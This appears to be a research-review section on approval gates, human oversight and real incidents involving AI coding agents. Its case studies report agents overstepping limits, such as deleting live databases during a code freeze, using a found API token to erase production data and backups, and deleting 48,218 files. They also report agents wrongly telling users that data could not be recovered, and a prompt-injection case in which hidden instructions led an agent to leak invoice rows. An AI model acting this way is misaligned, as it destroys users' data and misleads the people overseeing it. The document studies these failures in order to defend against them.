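A command's text may reveal little about its effects. For example, "make migrate" runs whatever the project's build file lists under that name. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a gate called Caper that runs each command before a reviewing model judges it. Caper saves a snapshot of the agent's container, runs the command in the container without network access, and gives the model a short report of what changed. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot.

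In one test, "make migrate" updated a database but also deleted three tables. Auto mode let it run. Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the reviewer blocked the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration script.

Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command ran destructive code. They paired each one with a task that had the same request and command but harmless code.

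| What the reviewer had | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper's reviewer, no report | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Caper's reviewer, predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Caper's reviewer, observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the report, a stricter reviewer prevented more harm, but mainly by blocking harmless commands as well. Predicting the effects left it just as likely to flag the twins. Wu and colleagues designed these tasks around hidden effects, which favors Caper. On SABER, a broader set of 682 tasks, 6.7% ended in harm with Caper, 14.8% with auto mode and 19.7% with no gate.

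Caper can undo only what happens inside its container. It could try out S2 on a local copy of the database, but it can't send the notice in S7 to see what happens. Cordon instead holds such actions back until it has checked the whole task.

### Looking for a way back first

POLAR allows an action only if it can first work out how to undo it. Kang and colleagues describe the process as follows:

1. POLAR rebuilds the current state from the database and the agent's completed tool calls.
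2. It takes the proposed actions in reverse order and searches a hand-written list for something that would undo each one, checking any conditions against the current state.
3. It refuses the action if the sequence is incomplete or if its least reversible step scores below 0.80.

An action that someone can only partly offset scores w(1 − l), where w is the list author's confidence in the entry and l is the weight given to what is lost. If w is 1 and l is 0.3, the score is 0.7, so POLAR refuses the action. It would also refuse S7, and S8 if the company had no backup.

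One weakness of POLAR is that it can approve a step based on a condition that later stops holding. Suppose the list allows "switch back" as long as customers have saved nothing in the new database. POLAR checks this before the switch, when it is still true, and approves S6. Seconds later, a customer may save data there, and the list would no longer allow switching back.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. The average task score rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 on airline tasks, where a mistaken booking can be hard to reverse. But the largest model's score on shop tasks fell from 0.455 to 0.213. Customers can legitimately ask for irreversible actions, so a gate that refuses all such actions will block some valid requests.

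The scores measure completed tasks, so they don't show how much harm POLAR prevented. A version that asks the user to confirm an action instead of refusing it would probably suit the database move better, but Kang and colleagues report no comparative results for it.

### The same action with and without permission

Whether an action can be reversed doesn't determine whether it is authorised. An agent may issue a refund while a manager's permission is in force, but not after the manager withdraws it. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether gates detect this difference. It uses 50 scenarios, each of which places one action in four situations that differ only in the evidence of permission. The action is permitted in two situations and forbidden in the other two, so a gate that always blocks or always approves gets half the situations wrong.

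Two of the eight gates tested judged all 160 cases correctly. This fits with Yang and colleagues' results, because here the model had both the policy and the evidence. The other six gates made mistakes, and one, which screens for harmful content, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden actions.

A broken gate can also have a low miss rate. In one run, a small model had to write its findings in a fixed format. The gate blocked all 80 forbidden actions, but the model had judged only 22 of them to be forbidden. The harness blocked the other 58 because the model's answers didn't fit the format. The gate also allowed just 10 of the 80 permitted actions. When software forced the answers into the right format, the gate still blocked every forbidden action and allowed 71 of the permitted ones.

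Yang and colleagues got a similar result when they put a stronger model in Claude Code's gate. Misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24, but the model refused to answer in all 197 cases that reached the second stage, and Claude Code blocks the action when it gets no answer.

Adding a second reviewer doesn't always improve decisions. On 1,215 requests from public access-control examples, the best single model in Jing and colleagues' test wrongly approved 1 of 448 forbidden requests and wrongly denied 10 of 767 permitted ones. Requiring a second model to approve each request as well eliminated the wrong approval, but it also blocked 171 permitted requests that the first model had allowed. The second model is worth adding only if preventing one wrong approval matters more than avoiding 171 needless stops. That might be true for deleting the only copy of a customer table, but not for editing a draft.

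## Do people catch dangerous actions when asked to approve them?

An approval gate works only if the person notices a bad request, and most people don't, at least when the request arrives during routine work. In the largest test, which Anthropic published in August 2026 when it made auto mode the default, 1,053 paid testers each received one dangerous command to approve, and only 143 (13.6%) refused it.

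### What the testers missed

Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew it was an evaluation, but not what the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89.0%).

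People refused 143 commands. The classifier also blocked 137 of these but allowed the other 6. It blocked another 800 commands that a person had approved.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring commands to pass both checks would stop 943 of them, or 89.6%. Adding the person raises the catch rate by 0.6 percentage points.

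People refused 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. If people and the classifier made their mistakes independently, people would have refused 13.6% of those commands, or about 16. The commands that got past the classifier were apparently harder for people to spot as well.

### Fatigue is only part of the problem

Anthropic describes approval fatigue as people clicking "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. Consistent with this, the testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fast clickers reach 50 prompts sooner, which could explain part of the drop, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the timing at random.

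But about five out of six testers approved the command even early on, when they were still fresh, so most of the dangerous commands would still have been approved without fatigue.

People also miss problems when they have time to look. For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave each of 36 programmers six small tasks to do with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks didn't reveal. The programmers knew these checks covered only basic functions. They found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

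Skill with Python helped (advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%), but experience with AI agents didn't. A visible failure made people more careful only for a short time. Programmers who met a hidden defect straight after a task with a failed check fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a failure early in the database move would do little to make people more careful by the time S8 came up.

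*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found in three user studies that people miss errors when they read a list of an agent's steps. Improving the display can even make matters worse, because a redesigned version raised people's confidence, especially when they were wrong.

### How far to trust the comparison

The testers were paid to finish a session and had no stake in the code, so they may have looked less carefully than a developer about to lose a week of work. Knowing they were in a study could also have made them more or less careful. Their level of expertise is unclear, because the article calls them professional testers while the caption of a chart Anthropic published with it calls them paid developers.

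Anthropic also doesn't report a false-positive rate for the testers or the classifier in this experiment, which matters because a reviewer who refused every action would have scored 100%. The company measured the classifier's false-positive rate at 0.4% in March, but there is no such figure for the testers.

The commands also made the classifier's task easier, because the danger was visible in their text. In the November rerun of AmPermBench, where the danger usually lay in a limit that the user hadn't stated, the same product let through about half of the unauthorised actions that reached its classifier. The 89% is therefore a poor guide to how the classifier would handle a command like the one in S8, which is either right or disastrous depending on whether the comparison in S4 was sound.

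Anthropic also has some evidence from real work. It took sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data, and had a model grade how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm meant harm at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level.

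These percentages describe flagged sessions only, so they are far higher than the rate across all sessions. Users also chose their own mode, and those who approved by hand may have had riskier work or older habits. The comparison would also be distorted if auto mode changes which sessions the safety systems flag. The same check does better in both the field data and the experiment, but the field data can't show how much of the difference auto mode caused.

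Without a classifier, many users still wouldn't review actions carefully themselves. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Nearly half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules are broad enough to allow any Python script.

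The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which is consistent with a catch rate of 13.6% if those reviews differ from the ones tested. If the classifier misses 11% of dangerous commands and a person catches a share h of those, 11% × (1 − h) get through. The testers' h was 6/116, so 10.4% would get through. An engineer who knows the customer table, expects a single question about S8 and checks for a backup before answering might catch 80% of the missed commands, which would leave about 2%. The 80% is a guess, and nobody has measured it.

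### Plans and single actions

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely. That may be true, but the rejection rate doesn't measure what share of dangerous actions people catch.

If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a reviewer who catches them all will reject only 0.1% of requests for being dangerous. A 3% rejection rate is therefore compatible with catching every dangerous action or none. The planted command revealed the testers' inattention. The 97% approval rate could not have, because it would be much the same if everyone read every prompt carefully.

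The 39% rejection rate for plans is just as hard to interpret. Users lose little by rejecting a plan, since no work has been done yet, and they may reject one because it lacks a detail or because reading it gave them a better idea. A plan also gives people more to disagree with than a command to list a folder. To measure attention, someone would have to plant a harmful step in a plan and count how many people noticed it.

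*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that approving a plan can't settle the details of later commands, but a person who sees every command may miss the one that matters among hundreds. Checks at selected points in the task are a middle option. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) says current agents usually ask for confirmation at the end, and it models where in a task to place checks instead. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) notes that the 48 participants in that study preferred intermediate checks because one early error can otherwise force a restart. In the database move, a check fits naturally after S4, when the user can look at the comparison before anything reaches a customer.

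### Prompts that show the consequence

An approval prompt usually shows the next command but not how the agent arrived at it. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the 290 cases of file damage collected in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026).

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a better approval prompt would matter. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all fine, and the request breaks the user's instruction only because of the raw rows copied into the file several steps earlier.

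The proposed approval prompt quotes the user's original instruction, shows the exact action and summarizes the combined effect in one sentence (in this example, that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows). The reviewer can open the recorded events behind that sentence. The facts in the prompt come from a log of the agent's tool calls, never from the agent's own account of what it did.

Eighty volunteers tested four kinds of prompt, 20 people to each. Everyone judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

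| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, original instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The last step, which only rearranged them, lowered unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points (95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more), so it may have made no difference. It didn't help when the violation depended on a chain of several steps, as people approved 7 of 30 such requests with either version.

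The biggest reason for caution is that six of the twelve requests were unsafe, and anyone who sees that many soon learns to look for them. Even with the plainest prompt, the volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests, over three times the rate of Anthropic's testers, who saw one dangerous command in a whole session. The tasks and people also differed.

Better prompts also take longer to read and block more legitimate work. If people answered 10,000 requests as they did in the study, and 10 of those requests were dangerous, the consequence prompt would stop about three more dangerous actions than the plainest prompt. People would also refuse about 580 more harmless requests and spend about 47 more hours reading. The extra time and refusals are worth accepting for S8, but not if the prompt is used for every command. A useful prompt for S8 might state that the command deletes the only copy of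 the customer table, that no backup exists and that the application has saved 212 new orders since the comparison.

Hossain and colleagues also used the log behind the prompt as an automatic gate, much as Cordon checks a task before committing it. Unsafe effects fell from 52 to 6 in 120 runs with one small model and from 58 to 7 with another. Each model also completed four fewer harmless tasks in 120. The researchers suggest letting the gate handle clear cases and asking people to review those where the log is incomplete.

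### Rules that users write in advance

If people judge badly in the middle of a task, they might do better by deciding beforehand what to allow. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. They all supervised the same simulated day, in which an assistant took 18 actions across email, travel and shopping. Seven of these, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the assigned tasks.

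One group approved or denied every action. A second group answered only the requests that a model forwarded to them. The third group began by writing four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information.

| | Every action | Model chose | Own rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
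| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The people with their own rules had the weakest protection. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision until mid-task, and then mostly said yes. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran, a person had approved 133. The difference in protection was statistically significant compared with the first group, but not with the second after correction for multiple comparisons.

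It is unclear why they said yes so often. The way prompts were assigned may explain part of it. They were asked only about categories they had marked "ask", so a person who distrusted a whole category had already blocked it and isn't counted in the 66.8%. This can't fully explain the result, because 60% of the overreaching actions still went ahead when those that ran or were stopped automatically are included, compared with 40% in the first group.

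The middle column is the most relevant to automatic gates. The model flagged all seven overreaching actions and three legitimate ones. People then approved nearly half of the seven, so a classifier that refers flagged actions to a user still lets through any that the user approves.

Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Everyone in the third group who saw the request to call the airport and confirm the flight approved it. They may have liked the idea, and users are entitled to widen a task. But people also approved 24 of 56 actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take.

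Yan suggests narrower rules based on what the user has already approved. For example, after several approved messages to the same person, the system could offer to allow messages to that recipient and keep asking about new ones. For the database move, the equivalent rule is "never delete a table without a backup" instead of "ask before deleting". This prevents the dangerous deletion without relying on a tired person to catch it.

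### How many questions a reviewer can answer

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simple model to ask how many actions a gate should send to a person. The reviewer judges perfectly for the first C requests and then tires. At request number ℓ, the chance of a correct judgement is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C)).

With C = 25, a reviewer who must approve every tool call in the database move has a 0.2 probability of catching a mistake in S8, which is the hundredth request. If the gate covers only S6, S7 and S8, the probability is 1.

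Sending too few actions to a human reviewer lets dangerous ones run unchecked, and sending too many wears the reviewer out. Turan studied this tradeoff using 125 coding-agent actions that a language model had scored for risk. Most of the actions were deliberately hard to judge.

| Capacity C | Best share to send | Dangerous actions that run | If the gate sends everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
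| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

This is a simulation with no human reviewers, and its optimum is below 100% largely because it assumes the decline. The assumed starting catch rate is also far too high, since Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% when fresh. Their results support the decline but little else in the formula. Still, the model draws attention to a problem that a gate's designer can easily ignore, which is that each needless question makes the next answer less reliable.

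Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as dangerous. Turan had a model label the 125 actions in the role of three reviewers. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. Real people might differ more or less than that.

### What practitioners say they do

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners in the summer of 2026 and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time, though people probably under-report this.

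About three-quarters of respondents said they check more closely when the agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 23.4% said they would never let an agent delete anything. This is encouraging for S8, but the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study also believed they had checked well enough.

Based on the interviews, Salerno and colleagues recommend that approval prompts show whether the action can be undone, and how. They also warn against software that learns from past approvals, because a user who repeatedly clicked "allow" may have been tired or rushing to meet a deadline. In their survey of 21 agent products, Wang and colleagues similarly criticize the "always allow" button, which expands the agent's permissions without anyone deciding to expand them.

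Refusing a request can be ambiguous too. After one interviewee denied several requests from Codex, the agent stopped asking and tried another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusal. Someone who rejects S8 might mean "don't use this command" or "keep the old table", and an agent that assumes the first meaning could empty the table instead of dropping it. Salerno and colleagues want prompts that let people say which they mean. Some products already offer more than yes or no. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand control back to an operator, who changes the details of the action before it runs.

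### From approving to interrupting

Experienced users rely less on approval prompts. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that the share passed 40% by around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

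Anthropic interprets this as users moving from checking each step to watching and stepping in when needed. But Claude Code required approval by default at the time, so some of the shift may be people changing a setting they disliked. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing context or a correction. Another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some came because users already had what they needed.

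Claude Code also stops by itself to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Of its stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches and 11% were to get approval for an action. People may think more about these questions than about routine prompts because the questions are rarer and require a real decision, but the study didn't measure the quality of the answers.

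Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers and found that they combine setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison in which the choice of oversight strategy had more effect on how often users encountered problematic actions than on whether they could correct them.

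On this evidence, Anthropic argues against rules requiring a person to approve every action, and says the important thing is being able to intervene. That is reasonable for most of the database move. Someone watching the copy in S3 has an hour to stop it, and can restore the new database afterwards. The deletion in S8 is over within a minute, probably before someone following the agent's output has read the command.

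## What went wrong when agents destroyed real data?

Agents have deleted live databases and tens of thousands of files faster than anyone could have stopped them. One deletion took nine seconds and another took 103 seconds. Most of the accounts are social media posts by the people who lost the data, so the details are less certain than experimental results. They still give a fair idea of which safeguards failed and what restored the data.

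### A database deleted during a code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent. According to Fortune, the project was under a "code and action freeze", which should have prevented any change to live systems. The agent deleted the live database anyway, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

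When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had panicked at empty query results, run unauthorised commands, and broken an instruction to wait for human approval. A model can list the commands it ran from its trajectory, but the trajectory doesn't record panic, so the agent's claim that it panicked is poor evidence of the cause.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, explained that an agent working in development had deleted data from the live production database. He said this "should never be possible". In response, Replit automatically separated development databases from production ones, improved its rollback, and started work on a planning-only mode. The separation matters most, because an agent that ignores a freeze can then damage only test data.

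The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data manually. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that still existed. He told Fortune that he would now challenge a claim like that.

### One call that deleted a database and its backups

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, had a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in a staging environment, a test version of the software that customers don't use. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* describes what happened next, mainly from Crane's account:

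1. The agent ran into a problem with a login credential.
2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting some stored data at Railway, the company's cloud provider.
3. It found an API token, a digital key for giving commands to Railway, in an unrelated file.
4. It used the token to make a single deletion call, and Railway's setup carried out the call without asking for confirmation.
5. The storage belonged to the live database. Railway kept the backups so close to it that the same call erased them too.

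The deletion took nine seconds. PocketOS's customers lost reservations and new signups, and some couldn't find records for people arriving to pick up cars.

Crane began rebuilding the data from Stripe payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later told Live Science that it had restored the data, and that it maintains "both user backups as well as disaster backups". It presumably used the disaster backups, since the call had erased the user backups. Railway didn't say in its statement whether the restored copy included the last reservations made before the deletion.

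Crane blamed the industry for connecting agents to live systems faster than it builds safeguards, and stressed that PocketOS had used a leading model with explicit safety rules. Live Science quotes the agent, which wrote that it had "guessed instead of verifying", but quotes no statement from the company Cursor.

That part of the agent's answer fits the events, since the agent acted as if the storage belonged to the test system, and a read-only query might have shown that it didn't. But the mistake caused a loss only because a key left in a file let the agent delete live data. Working in staging protects the live system only if the credentials the agent can reach are also limited to staging.

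### A test copy that led back to the original

In September 2026, a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* says the agent was repairing software for analysing historical stock-options data and had done most of the work successfully. One remaining job was to refresh a test copy of the project.

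*«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest account, describing how Claude deleted 48,000 files. The existing script couldn't update a copy of a project in place, so the agent wrote a new one that would delete the old copy first. The copy contained 614 junctions, Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. The new script followed these links into the original project and deleted files there, when it should have removed only the links themselves.

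The script logged 55,550 deleted files, of which only 7,332 belonged to the test copy. It deleted about 540 files per second, so stopping it after ten seconds would still have meant losing around 5,400 files. The script had already finished when the agent told the developer that it had broken something.

The deletion also included the folder that holds the project's Git history. The developer had no current copy in a remote repository, so they lost both the code and the usual way to recover it. Nobody has independently confirmed the loss, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that the developer has since deleted the original post.

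*Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) adds that the developer had told the agent to modify only the copy. Antipov doesn't mention this instruction. If the developer did give it, the agent probably didn't detect a violation, because every path the script used began inside the copy.

A preview of the files to be deleted might have looked correct, because a file reached through a junction appears under the copy's name. The most visible warning would have been the total, which was over seven times too high. The agent could have avoided the problem by renaming the old copy, building the new one and deleting the old one later. Renaming a folder doesn't affect the files its links lead to.

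### Lecture notes that Dropbox still had

Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports a smaller accident from November 2026. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes. He came back from lunch to a message that, according to PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły* (2026), said Claude had accidentally deleted the final autumn syllabus and a set of notes from a 2023 class, and that nobody could restore them.

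Baude recovered the files through Dropbox, an online storage service. Cross attributes the recovery to Dropbox's version history. The other two reports don't mention it, but it is the likely explanation, because synchronising a folder also copies deletions, so a deleted file can be recovered only if the service keeps older versions for a while.

Nobody has said which model or program Baude used, so the cause of the deletion is unclear. As in the Replit case, the agent wrongly reported that the data was gone for good. An agent can usually access the folder it works in but not the older copies on a storage company's servers. Its claims about whether data is recoverable are therefore unreliable, and the owner should check every backup before accepting the loss.

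### What 290 reports have in common

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, first released in April 2026, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing access to files, a broader sample than news stories, which favour the most dramatic cases. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026. Users had filed 205 of them as GitHub issues, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a public database of security flaws. They covered 13 products, most often Claude Code (97 reports) and Codex (61). The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action.

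Of the 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate a way to attack an agent, and 83 describe a weakness without any demonstrated damage. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed the agent's labels.

They sorted the causes by whether they lay with the model, the harness or the user. One report can have several causes.

| Contributing cause | Reports | Share |
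| --- | --- | --- |
| Model: wrong action | 130 | 45% |
| Model: instruction not followed | 56 | 19% |
| Model: followed an attacker's hidden instructions | 21 | 7% |
| Harness: existing protection failed | 147 | 51% |
| Harness: fixed policy too loose or too strict | 130 | 45% |
| User: approved everything automatically | 80 | 28% |
| User: approved without being able to see the effect | 31 | 11% |

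Wrong actions include 27 cases in which the model interpreted the task correctly but misused a tool. Willison (2025) quotes a typical case, in which Claude Code deleted most of the data on a user's Mac. The command was meant to remove three folders, "tests", "patches" and "plan", but it ended with "~/", which stands for the user's entire home folder. A rule allowing any command that begins with "rm -rf tests/" would have allowed this one.

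In 28 reports, the model had lost the user's instruction because the harness had shortened a long conversation. This apparently happened to Summer Yue, an alignment researcher at Meta, in February 2026, when an agent that had been told to wait for approval started deleting messages from Yue's inbox. Even a better model can't follow an instruction that is no longer in its context, so the harness has to store the instruction elsewhere, ideally as a rule that its approval gate enforces.

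Existing protections failed most often because rules for the harness's own file tools didn't apply to shell commands (77 reports). An agent blocked from reading a file with the built-in tool could still print it from the command line. In another 52 reports, a filter checked the wording of a command but not its effect.

Strict rules caused damage indirectly, because users turned them off. One Cursor user disabled delete protection so that the agent could delete duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The 80 cases of automatic approval happened for a similar reason, since people turn off approval prompts when there are too many to answer.

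The harness contributed to 218 reports (75%) and the model to 168 (58%), but this doesn't show that harnesses are the bigger problem. People use GitHub issues to report faults in a product, so a collection drawn mostly from GitHub will contain many harness faults.

In the 207 reports of confirmed harm or demonstrated attacks, 40% of the losses with a known outcome were permanent, 29% took substantial effort to reverse, and 31% were easy to reverse, for example with Git. Where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases. The agents in the four accidents from the news described above were not typical in this respect, since they all acknowledged the damage, though two did so only when asked.

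### Holding file changes for review

The same researchers built a file system, YoloFS, that doesn't rely on the agent or the user understanding a command in advance. Like Cordon, it holds file changes in a separate staging area until the end of the task, but it covers the whole disk. It works as follows:

1. After each command, it takes a snapshot and lists for the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can go back to an earlier snapshot.
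2. If a command tries to open a file in a sensitive place, such as a private key, YoloFS blocks it and asks the user. The rule applies to the file, so a differently worded command can't get around it.
3. At the end, the user reviews the overall changes and commits or discards them. The agent can't commit them itself.

Agents using YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other 3, the damage looked like part of the job, so the agents left it, but the changes stayed in the staging area, where the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time with or without YoloFS, but needed fewer answers from the user with it.

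Eleven tasks are too few for a reliable estimate, and people may skim a final review as they skim other prompts. Still, a list showing 48,218 deletions from a live project is much harder to miss than a command that runs a clean-up script. YoloFS works only on Linux, so it couldn't have helped that developer, who used Windows. It also can't control storage at an outside company, so in the PocketOS case it could at most have stopped the agent from reading the file with the token.

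### Keeping a backup out of reach

A backup protects against an agent only if the agent can't delete it with the access it has or can find. PocketOS had backups, but one call deleted them along with the database. The developer in the September accident had a Git history, but it was in a folder the script could reach. A remote repository is safer if the agent's login can't overwrite the repository's history.

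A backup also has to be recent. As with checkpoints, a failure loses half an interval of work on average, so a company with daily backups loses an average of half a day of changes. Records held by other companies can help restore part of the lost data. An agent's external effects are hard to undo, but they also leave records, and Crane used payments and emails to reconstruct lost reservations.

In the database move, the old table that S8 deletes is easier to protect than a live database. Customers stop saving data to it after S6, so a single backup made after that step will contain everything. Before the agent deletes anything, the company should restore the backup separately and compare it with the old table, as S4 did with the new table. The login that the agent uses for S8 must not work on the backup, and no file the agent can read should contain a login that does.

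### Why accident reports give no rate

We can't calculate an accident rate from these reports because nobody knows the total number of runs, and the reports cover only accidents that someone noticed and chose to publish. The share of permanent losses is probably higher in these reports than among all accidents, since a lost afternoon's work seldom makes the news.

The same problem affects the 28% of reports that involved automatic approval. Let s be the share of accidents with automatic approval and u its share of all use. If people are equally likely to report either kind of accident, the risk with automatic approval is

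[s / (1 − s)] / [u / (1 − u)]

times the risk without it. If automatic approval accounts for 10% of use, the result is 3.4, and it looks dangerous. At 50%, the result is 0.4, and it looks safer than asking. Anthropic's figure that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks off would give 1.1, or almost no difference. That figure covers one product and a later period, so it doesn't settle the question, but it shows how little the 80 reports reveal by themselves.

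### The accidents and the barriers

| Accident | Instruction | Permission | Gate | Checkpoint | Separate backup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replit, July 2025 | Freeze, ignored | Development agent could change live data | Didn't stop the deletion | Agent wrongly ruled out rollback; owner recovered the data | None reported |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Safety rules, ignored | Stray token could delete live storage | No confirmation required | Backups erased in the same call | Railway restored the data |
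| 48,000 files, September 2026 | Reportedly "only the copy" | Script could delete the original | Didn't stop the script | Git history damaged | No current one |
| Baude's notes, November 2026 | Update page numbers | Agent could delete the files | Didn't stop the deletion | None reported | Dropbox had the files |

The first three barriers failed in every row, partly because the table includes only reported accidents. When a gate stops a deletion, there is no accident to report, so the table can't show how often gates work or whether backups are more useful than gates. After those barriers failed, the only owner without a reported recovery was the one whose history the script could reach and who had no current copy elsewhere.

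## How reliable are these agents over a whole task?

Repeated tests can give a failure rate for agents, unlike accident reports. The rate depends on what a test counts as success, which could be finishing a task once, finishing it on every attempt, or finishing it without doing anything the user hadn't authorised.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured all three with 286 short tasks in areas such as office work, travel and finance. They tested 24 agents, each a combination of a model, a reasoning setting and a harness. The agents finished the task in 92.2% of 6,864 runs, but finished it without overreach in only 74.6%. Every agent also attempted 30 of the tasks three times, and in 63.6% of those cases it finished without overreach on all three attempts.

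### Time horizons

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task an agent can finish. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. Skilled people attempt each task, and their average successful time becomes the task's length.
2. The agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length.
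4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

If t is the task's length and T is the 50% horizon, the curve has the form

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^β),

where a larger β means that success falls more steeply as tasks get longer. The horizon measures difficulty, not running time. An agent that succeeds at a two-hour task usually does it several times faster than a person would.

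*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on METR's newest tasks, most of which involve software. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. Horizons now double about every 3.6 months, or tenfold growth per year. The paper that introduced the measure, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found a doubling time of about seven months, or roughly threefold growth per year.

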